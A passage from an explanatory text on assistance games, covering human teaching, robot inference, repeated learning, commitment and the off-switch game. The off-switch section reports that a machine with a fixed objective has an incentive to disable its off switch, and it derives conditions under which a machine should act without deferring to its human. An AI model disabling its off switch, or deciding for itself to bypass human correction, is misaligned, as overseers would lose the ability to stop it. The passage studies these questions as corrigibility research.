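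Milli and Dragan compared a simulated robot that expected people to teach with one that expected ordinary expert behaviour. They used data from 60 people who moved through a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points of a learner who would watch them. Each robot then guessed which of eight possible reward functions a participant had. The robot that expected teaching did worst with people who were not teaching. Even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the other robot, though that difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation hurts a robot more if it relies on teaching.

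### Learning over many rounds

Players who meet often can learn each other's habits instead of predicting them. In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game of T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current goal and acts. The assistant sees her action and replies, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike in a CIRL game, the goal can change from round to round, and the assistant sees the reward. In practice, someone would have to tell the assistant after each round how well it did.

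They measure success by *assistance regret*:

α · max over (πᴴ, πᴿ) of Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ rₜ.

The first sum is what a fixed policy pair would have earned on the goals that came up, and the second is what the players earned. The players aim for a share α of the best fixed pair's reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall from that share disappears over time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best fixed pair would have averaged 0.9 per round, the players' long-run average is at least about 0.57.

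### Where the 63 per cent comes from

Suppose a helper can serve one of four dishes. The human has six equally likely goals, and each goal is satisfied by a different pair of dishes. She can ring a bell once or twice. If one ring means dish 1 and two rings mean dish 2, she can get what she wants unless her goal is the one satisfied only by dishes 3 and 4, so she succeeds with probability 5/6. No other policy does better.

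This is a small case of the maximum coverage problem described earlier, with one reply for each signal. Extra replies bring diminishing returns. Dish 2 satisfies three goals on its own but adds only two if dish 1 is already available. Functions with this property are called *submodular*. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has the same structure, including games where the human's action affects the reward directly. To handle rewards other than 0 and 1, they split each reward into levels and treat reaching each level as a separate coverage problem.

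Their algorithm first solves an easier problem, in which the helper may divide each signal among several dishes. In the example, the helper can give each dish a weight of 1/4 under each signal. Two dishes satisfy each goal, so their weights over the two signals add to 1, and the goal counts as fully satisfied in the easier problem.

A real helper has to choose one dish per signal. If it chooses at random according to the weights, each signal leads to an unsuitable dish half the time. Both signals fail with probability 1/4, so the human can get what she wants with probability 3/4. With *k* signals, each of which leads to a suitable dish with probability 1/*k*, the chance that all fail is

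(1 − 1/k)ᵏ.

This is 0.30 for three signals and 0.35 for ten, and it rises toward 1/e, or about 0.37, as the number of signals grows. Random choice therefore keeps at least 1 − 1/e of the easier problem's value, and that value is never lower than the true optimum. The paper uses a more elaborate rounding method with the same guarantee.

Fast algorithms are unlikely to offer a better guarantee. Guaranteeing more than this share is NP-hard in the one-round problem, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend the result to learning. If fast learners could approach a larger share in every game, someone could have them play a game built from a coverage problem and check the policies they used. This would distinguish problems with a complete cover from those where every choice covers only about 63 per cent. It would also imply RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem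 in NP, and researchers consider that very unlikely. The limit applies to guarantees for all games, and players can do better in particular ones, as the dishes example shows.

### A steady human and an adaptable assistant

The two players use different algorithms. After each round, the human uses the goals so far to compute a policy for herself and one for the assistant, then follows her own. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action that tracks which replies have earned the most reward. Each learner uses Fixed-Share, a method that keeps some weight on every reply so it can adapt quickly when the best one changes. The assistant needs to know only its own actions, the human's actions and the rewards.

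The assistant must relearn its replies each time the human changes her plan, so the paper's planning algorithm changes it only about √T times. The assistant's regret after S changes grows roughly as √(T·S). With S = √T, this is

√(T · √T) = T^(3/4).

For 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 per round. Halving the shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds. The full bound also has factors for the number of actions. With two human actions and four assistant actions, it guarantees nothing until about 4 billion rounds if the hidden constant is 1. Actual play may improve much sooner, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the factors for the number of actions may be larger than necessary.

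The players can reduce the regret to about √T if they share a random string of human actions and a code for assistant policies before they start. When the human changes her plan, she plays the string as an alert and then spells out the assistant's new policy in code. For 10,000 rounds of the game with two signals and four dishes, the string is 27 actions long and encoding the policy takes 4 more actions. The chance that the string ever appears by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. But this still requires a small prior agreement, and nobody knows whether the same rate is possible without one.

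The guarantee also requires that the players' actions do not affect the sequence of goals. Suppose there are three goals and two signals, and an opponent picks each goal after studying the players' past behaviour. The opponent can limit the players to average earnings of 1/2, while the best fixed pair would have earned at least 2/3. A person whose wishes change in response to the help she gets would also break this assumption, though she would seldom do as much damage as a deliberate opponent.

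Few people would run the human's algorithm, and the joint guarantee doesn't apply to those who don't. But the assistant's algorithm still learns good replies to any signalling habit that a person keeps for long enough, although a different habit may work better.

### Committing and responding

A machine can settle the convention by announcing its policy. In the paperclips game, it could announce that it will make more of whatever the human makes, and she would have no reason to guess that it follows the reversed convention. But the machine must choose what to announce without knowing her goal. Kleine Büning and colleagues let it learn from her responses over many episodes, without ever seeing the reward.

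The machine can learn what the human values by varying its policy and observing her choices. Suppose one room is worth 1 to her, and another, which is always open, is worth an amount *w* that the machine doesn't know. The machine commits to unlocking the first room with probability *q*. She can try only one room, so she picks the first if *q* is greater than *w* and the second if it is less. If *w* = 0.6, she picks the second room at *q* = 0.5 and the first at *q* = 0.75, so the machine can infer that *w* is between 0.5 and 0.75.

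Each response from the human rules out every reward function under which it would not have been optimal. The algorithm picks a remaining reward function at random, commits to the best policy for it, observes her response and repeats. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average regret falls to zero, but they do not say how fast. The proof assumes that the human always responds optimally and breaks ties at random, and that the machine sees her whole policy after each episode. It also assumes that for any wrong reward function that leads to a bad joint policy, one of her optimal responses can rule it out.

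How much the machine can learn from the human's response depends on its power over her surroundings. If it had full control over the effects of her actions, a single well-chosen policy would be enough to identify the reward function, apart from its scale and a constant, which do not affect her choices. In the mazes described earlier, the machine had much less power because it could unlock only two doors at a time. Its regret still fell over the episodes, even when the simulated human was noisily rational and the machine saw only her path.

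### What each approach asks of the human

| Approach | What the human must do | What the machine must observe | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of mutual reasoning | Anticipate a machine that takes her for an expert | Her action | The optimum in action-separable games |
| Repeated learning | Follow her half of a plan computed for both, and change it seldom | Her action and the reward in every round | About 63 per cent of the best fixed pair's reward in the long run |
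| Commitment | Know the machine's policy and respond optimally | Her whole policy in every episode | The optimum in the long run, if her responses expose harmful errors |

Commitment is the least demanding approach for the human if the machine's policy is simple enough to explain. Once she knows the policy, she can plan her own actions around it without working out what the machine believes about her. A policy that covers thousands of situations would be much harder to explain.

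Commitment and repeated learning also expose the human to the machine's mistakes while it learns. That may be acceptable for a helper that serves dinner every night, but not for a task that happens only once or one where an early mistake can't be undone. Mutual reasoning suits such tasks better in principle because it needs no trial rounds, but without them the machine can't use earlier rounds to discover that its model of her is wrong.

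## How the human teaches and the machine interprets in a solution

The reward in an assistance game depends only on results, so neither player is rewarded for teaching, asking questions or waiting. Solutions still include these actions when they increase the pair's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that sharing one reward gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn.

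### A cook who does nothing

In the kitchen game, Malik and colleagues describe an optimal policy pair in which the robot starts by adding meat, which both dishes need. At the same time, the human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. The robot then knows which dish she wants, and the pair can finish it on the second step by adding one unit of bread and one of tomato for the soup, or two of bread for the sandwich.

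A human cooking alone would only delay her sandwich by doing nothing. With the robot's help, she can skip one turn without delay, because a sandwich takes three units and two cooks can add four in two steps. She can use that spare turn as a signal.

Malik and colleagues explain that adding an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. With only two dishes, however, bread would signal the sandwich just as well if the robot expected it and nobody made mistakes. The robot would add meat while she added bread, and one more unit of bread would finish the sandwich on the second step.

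In other games, the human loses some reward by signaling. In the earlier two-goal game, she gave up a reward of 1 so that the machine could earn 3, and in the paperclips game she sometimes made a slightly less valuable batch to get a better reply from the machine. She should signal whenever the machine's better reply adds more reward than she loses by signaling.

### Reading an action against its alternatives

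To interpret an action, the robot compares how likely the human was to take it under each goal. Suppose again that the robot gives the sandwich a probability of 0.7, and that a perfectly rational person who acts as if alone is equally likely to start with any ingredient her dish needs. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs:

| Her first action | Belief in the sandwich if she acts as if alone | Belief in the sandwich if she teaches |
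|---|---|---|
| Meat or bread | 0.78 | She never starts this way |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Undefined | 1 |

The undefined entry arises because a rational person cooking alone never waits, whichever dish she wants, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

Modelling the human as noisily rational avoids this problem, but the robot then learns little from the pause. With γ = 0.9 and β = 5, for someone making a sandwich alone, a useful ingredient is worth 0.9³ = 0.73, waiting is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66 and tomatoes are worth 0, so she waits 26 per cent of the time. The same calculation for soup gives 19 per cent. Her waiting therefore raises the robot's belief that she wants a sandwich only from 0.70 to 0.75. The pause clearly indicates a sandwich only if the robot can rely on her to add tomatoes when she wants soup.

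Malik and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution in simulated kitchens with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes. The human and robot always made the right dish when they followed the optimal solution, but failed up to half the time when the human acted as if alone and the robot inferred the dish from her behaviour.

### When to wait and when to ask

By starting with meat, the robot keeps its options open and makes progress before it knows which dish she wants.

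Waiting can also be the best move. Suppose the human acts as if alone, the robot has added meat and she has added bread. The robot's belief in the sandwich is now 0.78. On the next step, she will add bread for a sandwich or a tomato for soup. If the robot adds a tomato too, it ruins the sandwich. If it does nothing, she finishes the sandwich in one step or the soup in two. Waiting is therefore worth

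0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.81 = 0.88.

If the robot could ask which dish she wants and get an immediate answer, it would add a tomato only for soup. Either dish would then be ready after one step, for a value of 0.90. The answer is worth only 0.02 because her next action will reveal the dish anyway.

A deadline changes this. If the meal has to be ready after one more step, waiting is worth 0.70 because the soup will be late, and her answer is worth 0.20. If we subtract 0.05 for bothering her with a question, the robot should ask when there is a deadline and wait when there isn't.

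### Acting and learning in one policy

Many systems separate learning from acting. In *reward learning*, a machine first estimates a reward function from human feedback and then plans with that estimate. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020), a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, argues for combining learning and acting. *Benefits and Shortcomings of Assistance*, a later Cambridge seminar by the Machine Learning Reading Group @ CUED, describes the combined approach as a single policy that infers a person's preferences and acts on them. The human is part of the environment in this approach, so the machine can benefit even if she never plans to teach it.

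The kitchen shows what separating the two stages can lose. Suppose the human signals a sandwich with bread and soup with tomatoes. A two-stage robot does nothing on the first step except watch. The pair can still finish a sandwich on the second step, but soup needs three more units and takes until the third. A robot that adds meat while it watches can help finish either dish on the second step. With γ = 0.9, the single policy earns 0.81 and the two-stage robot earns

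0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.79.

The difference is small because only one step is wasted. But with a deadline of two steps, the two-stage robot would never serve soup on time.

Combining the stages also affects what the machine tries to learn. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), citing Shah and colleagues, notes that an assistant can reduce the uncertainty that matters for its own decisions. A kitchen robot has no reason to ask about onion soup if there are no onions. In a separate learning stage, the machine may ask about such details because it is trying to learn an accurate reward function before anyone knows which decisions will depend on it.

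The machine can also learn from what people did before it arrived. Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can use the state of a room to infer what it should leave alone. But if the robot simply maximised the inferred reward, it would tend to keep everything as it was. Shah therefore uses the inference as a prior belief about a reward that only the human knows, and the robot updates that belief as it interacts with the human.

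A single policy is harder to compute because computing it requires predicting what the human will do later and what each action will reveal. A two-stage system can instead pass its estimate to an ordinary planner.

### Demonstrations that teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used their grid simulation to test teaching. The simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the task while it learned from her path. The robot then started from a random position and acted alone. The reward in each cell was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point. The researchers sampled 500 sets of weights, with each weight between −1 and 1.

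The robot used *maximum-entropy IRL*, which applies the noisily rational model to whole paths. It looked for weights that would explain the path's *feature counts*, the total amount of each feature along it.

The expert human simply maximised her own reward during the demonstration. The instructive human chose the path τ that maximised

θ · φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) stands for the path's feature counts, and φ_θ for the average counts the robot would expect from someone with the true weights θ. η sets how much she cares about matching those averages.

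For example, suppose a demonstration consists of ten visits to two places, worth 1 and 0.8 per visit, and travel takes no time. An expert visits the first place ten times and earns 10. Suppose the robot would expect six visits to the first place and four to the second from someone with these preferences. With η = 0.05, the expert demonstration scores 10 − 0.05 × (4² + 4²) = 8.4. Seven visits to the first place and three to the second score 9.4 − 0.05 × (1² + 1²) = 9.3, the highest possible. The human gives up 0.6 in reward to show the robot that the second place is valuable too.

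A sample run in the paper shows the same pattern. The expert went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive human visited both areas of high reward.

The main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true weights. Two other measures compared the inferred reward with the true one. Instructive demonstrations did significantly better on all three measures, with both 3 and 10 features. On the two secondary measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret to mean that 3 features are easier to teach.

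The two-place example also helps explain why the robot in this experiment did best when it assumed a moderate level of rationality, λ. The table shows how many of ten visits the robot would expect each place to get if the first is worth 1.

| Assumed rationality | Second place is worth 0.8 | Second place is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| λ = 2 | 6 and 4 | 9.8 and 0.2 |
| λ = 50 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |

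The human can show the robot whether the second place is good or bad at λ = 2, but not at λ = 0 or λ = 50, where the robot expects the same visits in either case.

This experiment measures how much a human can gain by adapting to a robot that uses a known learning method. That method did not account for the human teaching the robot, and no real people took part.

### The human's share of the improvement

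Malik and colleagues paired each of four robots with each of four kinds of human in the simulated four-recipe kitchen test described earlier. The table compares the robot that expects rational teaching with one that expects a rational human acting as if alone, and also gives the average for all four robots.

| Actual human | Robot expects rational teaching | Robot expects a rational human acting as if alone | Average of four robots |
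|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, perfectly rational | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Teaches, noisily rational | 96% | 97% | 91% |
| Acts as if alone, perfectly rational | 74% | 70% | 70% |
| Acts as if alone, noisily rational | 36% | 38% | 41% |

The human's teaching made a large difference in this game. The averages fall from over 90 per cent with a human who teaches to about 70 per cent with a rational human who doesn't and about 40 per cent with a noisy human who doesn't. The first two robots do almost equally well with every human, so whether the robot expected teaching made very little difference.

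The robot's model of the human still mattered in one case. The robot trained for a noisy human who acts as if alone succeeded only 75 per cent of the time with either teaching human, probably because it treated clear signals as possible mistakes.

A follow-up simulation used ten versions of the human's decision making, including some with a bias towards doing nothing. As before, teaching led to more success and made the pair less sensitive to the human's mistakes.

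### Do people teach?

Malik and colleagues also ran what they call a very preliminary study with 12 people. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots, one trained to expect teaching and one trained to expect a person acting as if alone. There were two to five recipes, and the person and robot had two steps to finish the right one.

Overall, the robot that expected teaching did only marginally better (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, but the two robots performed similarly with two, three or four. Ten participants preferred the robot that expected teaching, and nine found it easier to work with.

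However, the researchers told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not. The study therefore doesn't show whether people teach without a prompt, and the labels may have influenced the ratings. Many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one said she always tried to rule out the wrong recipes quickly. This suggests teaching may come naturally in a short task, but most participants were young men with technical backgrounds.

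The later Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues did not test whether participants chose their actions to teach the assistant.

A person also can't teach a preference that she hasn't discovered yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates a human who repeatedly chooses among options while she learns how much she likes each one. An assistant with the right model of her learning improved the results for most kinds of simulated learner. An assistant that assumed she already knew her preferences and only made random errors could mistake her early experiments for settled tastes, and do worse than no assistant.

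### Which wrong assumption costs more

A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach has to choose how the robot should interpret them. In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot watches a person cross a park. The robot knows the pavement is allowed, but not whether the grass is. If the grass is allowed, a person who acts as if alone takes each route half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass. Neither walks on the grass if it is forbidden.

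Suppose the grass is allowed with probability 0.5. The robot gains 1 by crossing allowed grass, loses 1 by crossing forbidden grass and gets 0 on the pavement. It can also ask first, but asking loses it 0.1.

After seeing the person on the pavement, a robot that expects no teaching gives the grass a one-third chance of being allowed, so it asks. A robot that expects teaching concludes that the grass is forbidden and doesn't ask. The average rewards are:

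| Robot's assumption | She teaches | She acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| She teaches | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| She acts as if alone | 0.45 | 0.425 |

The robot loses 0.175 if it wrongly expects teaching and 0.05 if it wrongly expects none. If it has to adopt one assumption, it should expect teaching only if the chance that the human teaches is above about 78 per cent.

The inequalities from Milli and Dragan given earlier put these four rewards in the same order in every game. If H₀ acts as if alone, H₁ teaches R₀, and R₀ and R₁ are the best responses to H₀ and H₁, then

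U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The middle inequality holds only if teaching does no harm when the robot doesn't expect it. Doing nothing to signal a sandwich may fail this condition, because R₀ learns so little from the pause.

The result makes R₀ the safer choice in the worst case, but it doesn't show that wrongly expecting teaching always loses more. In the earlier block game with an initial belief of 0.3, wrongly expecting teaching lost 0.1, while failing to expect it lost 0.6. A designer with good evidence that people teach may reasonably accept the extra risk.

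The data that Milli and Dragan used, from 60 people in a grid, suggest that such evidence is hard to get. The model of someone acting as if alone fitted 89.7 per cent of the participants who had no reason to teach, while the teaching model fitted only 70.0 per cent of those who did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed.

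That drop explains only part of the result with real people. The robot that expected teaching still did better than the other robot in the simulated mixture, but slightly worse with the real participants who were trying to teach. People must also have departed from the teaching model in ways the mixture didn't capture.

### Better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan gave the robot a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted the participants' actions much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve.

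A small example from their paper shows how a model that predicts actions better can be worse at inferring goals. In nine observations, a person with goal 1 takes *x* twice and *y* once, and a person with goal 2 takes *y* twice and *z* four times. Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly. Model 2 gives the same probabilities for goal 1 but swaps those of *y* and *z* for goal 2.

| Model | Probability of y under goal 1 | Probability of y under goal 2 | Belief in goal 2 after y |
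|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Model 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Model 1 makes the nine actions four times as probable as Model 2 does, but the robot has to infer the goal from the action, starting with equal belief in both goals. Both models identify the goal after *x* or *z*, so they differ only on the three observations of *y*. Model 1 gives the three true goals a joint probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125, and Model 2 gives them 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148. (The paper includes one factor of 2/3 too many, but its conclusion is right.) Model 2 does better because its error happens to compensate for the equal starting beliefs, which don't reflect that goal 2 is twice as common in the data.

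A designer therefore has to test both how well the robot infers goals and how well its model predicts behaviour. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may also be easier for people to teach, since a person can choose an informative action only if she has some idea of how the robot will interpret it.

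## Whether to defer on a single decision

A robot that has watched the human for a while can act on its best guess about her goal, or it can tell her what it intends to do and let her stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this choice to a game in which each player makes one decision. A machine with a fixed objective usually can't achieve it once it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. They asked when a machine that pursues the human's objective would rather leave the switch alone. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, point out that the same model covers any case in which a machine can leave a decision to a human.

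### The moves and the payoffs

The machine is considering a single action, which is worth *U* to the human. She knows *U*, but the machine has only a belief about it. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to clear out the fridge. Doing so is worth 10 if the food is old and −40 if the food is for tomorrow's party. The robot gives these cases probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

The machine moves first. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it proposes, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off. Both players receive the same reward, which is 0 if the machine does not act.

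| Machine's move | If the human would allow it | If the human would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | U | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes and waits | U | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth *U*. The incentive to defer is the value of proposing minus the value of the machine's best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

The machine should defer if Δ is positive and decide for itself if Δ is negative.

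### A human who never errs

A rational human allows the action if *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)], because stopping a harmful action gives 0 instead of a loss. In the fridge example, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and acting is worth 9 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so Δ = 4.

To see that Δ can never be negative here, write *B* = E[max(U, 0)] for the action's expected benefit and *L* = E[max(−U, 0)] for its expected harm. Acting is worth *B* − *L*, switching off is worth 0 and deferring is worth *B*. Deferring therefore beats acting by *L* and beats switching off by *B*, which gives

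Δ = min{B, L}.

Neither *B* nor *L* can be negative, so neither can Δ. If the action might help and might do harm, *B* and *L* are both positive, and so is Δ. This is Theorem 1 of the paper, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to Good's theorem because her decision gives the machine free information about the sign of *U*. She doesn't have to explain her goal or put a number on it, because a yes or no is enough to choose between two outcomes.

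The result holds even if the machine is very confident. If the robot gave the party food a probability of only 0.001, it would still gain by deferring, but only by 0.04. If it were certain of *U*, it would gain nothing. By Corollary 1 of the paper, deferring is then optimal only if the human is rational, and even then it is no better than acting. If she might make the wrong choice, the machine expects to lose by asking her. A conventional machine that takes its objective for granted is in this position.

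### Why her answer has to depend on U

Suppose the human allows the action with a fixed probability *p*, whatever it is worth. Her decision then carries no information about the action's value, and deferring is worth *p*·E[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so deferring can't be better than both. For example, if she lets the robot clear the fridge 90 per cent of the time regardless of what is in it, and acting is worth 5, deferring is worth 4.5.

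The general formula separates what the machine gains from her judgement from what it loses to her interruptions. Write μ for E[U], and call it a *correction* when she overrides the machine's best guess. If μ is positive, the machine's best guess is to act, and she corrects it by stopping it. If μ is negative, she corrects it by allowing the action. The definition of covariance gives

E[π(U)·U] = Cov(π(U), U) + μ·E[π(U)],

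and subtracting the value of the best alternative leaves

Δ = Cov(π(U), U) − |μ|·Pr(correction).

The covariance is positive if the human is more likely to allow better actions. In the fridge example, the covariance for a rational human is 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. She corrects the robot with probability 0.1, so the second term, the loss, is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and Δ is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, as before. If the human answers at random, the covariance is 0 and only the loss remains.

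The machine can gain by deferring if the human's response depends on *U*, even when she is modelled as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the random case as treating her as an ordinary part of the environment. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model also makes her part of the environment, but her behaviour there depends on her goal, so deferring can still help.

### A normally distributed belief

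Suppose the machine's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. Acting is worth 1. With a rational human, deferring is worth

E[max(U, 0)] = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ) = 0.69 + 0.70 = 1.40,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Δ is therefore about 0.40.

Theorem 2 of the paper gives the same answer by another route. For a normal belief,

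Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(correction).

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, or how fast her probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. This is the covariance formula again, because Cov(π(U), U) = σ²·E[π′(U)] by a standard identity for normal variables.

A rational human's π jumps from 0 to 1 at *U* = 0. All of its slope is there, so E[π′(U)] equals the density of the machine's belief at 0, which is 0.176. Multiplying by σ² = 4 gives 0.70. She corrects the machine whenever *U* is negative, which has probability 0.31, so the second term is 1 × 0.31. The difference between the unrounded terms is 0.40.

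The second term is what the machine would lose if a random fault stopped it 31 per cent of the time. The first term is what it gains because her interruptions aren't random. This gain grows with the machine's uncertainty, since her judgement is more useful when the machine has less information. If she were more likely to stop better actions than worse ones, the first term would be negative and deferring would never be worthwhile.

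Both the mean and the standard deviation affect how much the machine gains from a rational human:

| Mean of U | Standard deviation | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.06 |

A fairly confident machine still has an incentive to defer, but the incentive may be so weak that a small drawback to deferring or an occasional human mistake would cancel it.

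### A human who errs when little is at stake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisily rational human. In the notation used earlier, she allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)).

(Their own β is the reciprocal of this one, so a large value in their paper means an unreliable human.) She makes most of her mistakes when *U* is close to 0, where they matter least. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the results are:

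| Human's rationality β | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| 0 (random) | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Δ is exactly zero at β = 0.5, and this is a case of a simple rule. With a normal belief, the machine should defer to a noisily rational human if

β > 2|μ| / σ².

To derive it for a positive mean, note that deferring and acting are equally good if the average of *U*·(1 − π(U)) is zero. Apart from a constant, that average is

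∫ U · exp(−U²/2σ²) · exp(μU/σ²) / (1 + exp(βU)) dU.

If β = 2μ/σ², the final fraction is 1 / (exp(μU/σ²) + exp(−μU/σ²)), which is the same for *U* and −*U*, so the positive and negative halves of the integral cancel. Deferring gets better as the human becomes more rational, so the machine should defer when β is above this value and act when it is below. The same argument applies when the mean is negative, with switching off in place of acting.

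If the mean is 0, the machine should defer to anyone who does better than chance. If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, the machine should defer only if β is above 6. Someone with β = 6 correctly judges an action worth 0.5 about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for someone with β = 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is almost certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler has little idea when the car should stop, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They add that the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning, so the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

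### A rule for any belief and any mistakes

Real beliefs are often not normal, and people's mistakes need not follow the Boltzmann formula. The fridge example has only two possible outcomes, and a tired person might make a serious mistake as easily as a trivial one. Wängberg and colleagues therefore let the machine hold any belief and assume only that the human picks the better option with some probability. That probability may differ for good and bad actions. They then calculate the value of each move from five statistics:

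| Symbol | Meaning | Fridge example |
|---|---|---|
| p⁺ | Probability that U is at least 0 | 0.9 |
| e⁺ | Average of U when it is at least 0 | 10 |
| e⁻ | Average of U when it is negative | −40 |
| r⁺ | Probability that she allows a good action | 1 − ε |
| r⁻ | Probability that she stops a bad action | 1 − ε |

The probability that *U* is negative is p⁻ = 1 − p⁺. In the example, ε is her error rate, which is the same for both kinds of action.

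The rule for deferring follows from one observation. Compared with acting, deferring changes the outcome only when she stops the machine. She then either prevents a harm or throws away a benefit. The machine should therefore defer rather than act if the expected harm she would rightly stop exceeds the expected benefit she would wrongly stop:

p⁻ · r⁻ · |e⁻| > p⁺ · (1 − r⁺) · e⁺

For the fridge, the condition is 4(1 − ε) > 9ε, so the robot should defer if her error rate is below 4/13, or about 31 per cent. If clearing out the party food were worth −10 instead of −40, the condition would be 1 − ε > 9ε, and the limit would fall to 10 per cent.

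In the version with equal stakes, the robot should defer only if the human is right more than 90 per cent of the time, because its own guess is already that accurate. In the original version, the robot should defer even to someone less accurate than itself. For example, someone who errs 30 per cent of the time loses, on average, a benefit of 2.7 but prevents a harm of 2.8.

Her two kinds of mistake don't matter equally. If she stops every harmful action but also some good ones, the robot should defer to her as long as she stops fewer than 4/9 of the good ones. If she allows every good action but fails to stop most of the harmful ones, the robot never does worse by deferring than by acting without asking, because it would have taken those harmful actions anyway. If she approves everything, deferring has the same result as acting without asking.

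The comparison with switching off works the other way round, because deferring changes that outcome only when she allows the action. Deferring is better if the expected benefit she would rightly allow exceeds the expected harm she would wrongly allow:

p⁺ · r⁺ · e⁺ > p⁻ · (1 − r⁻) · |e⁻|

If the probability of party food were one half, clearing the fridge would be worth −15 on average, so the robot's best alternative to deferring would be to switch off. Deferring would be better than that if 5(1 − ε) > 20ε, which means her error rate ε must be below 20 per cent. The main concern would now be that she might approve carelessly.

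If her error rate is the same for good and bad actions, both conditions fit into one formula:

Δ = min{B, L} − ε·(B + L)

The machine should defer if ε is below the smaller of *B* and *L*, divided by *B* + *L*. This limit is never above one half. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where a machine chooses between two actions while an adversary also acts. If the human is right half the time, the machine is at best indifferent between asking her and acting alone.

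They also study two robots that can both ask for supervision. When neither robot can interfere with the other, a more rational human makes both more willing to ask. But when each robot's best action may depend on what the other does, a more rational human can make a robot less willing to ask. The rule for one machine therefore doesn't always hold for each member of a team.

### What five statistics leave out

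Wängberg and colleagues present their result as complete for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. But multiplying r⁺ by e⁺ assumes that, among good actions, she is no more likely to make a mistake about a small benefit than about a large one. The same goes for harms.

Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, so the average is 10. The human wrongly stops actions worth 1 20 per cent of the time and never stops those worth 19. Her average error rate is 10 per cent, so the five statistics give an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 per good action. The true loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. The five statistics make deferring look worse than it is when the human is noisily rational, because she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake.

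The rule in words remains exact if the analyst averages the harms and benefits she actually stops:

E[−U·(1 − π(U)) when U < 0] > E[U·(1 − π(U)) when U > 0]

In an appendix that reconstructs the one-machine game, Dable-Heath and colleagues simplify further by describing the machine's belief by the probability that the action is better than switching off, and the human by her average probability of choosing correctly. They reason that the solution depends only on which outcomes are better, not on how much better they are. The fridge example shows that the size of the difference also matters. With an error rate of 20 per cent, the robot should defer if the party food is worth −40 and act if it is worth −10, though the probabilities are the same in both cases.

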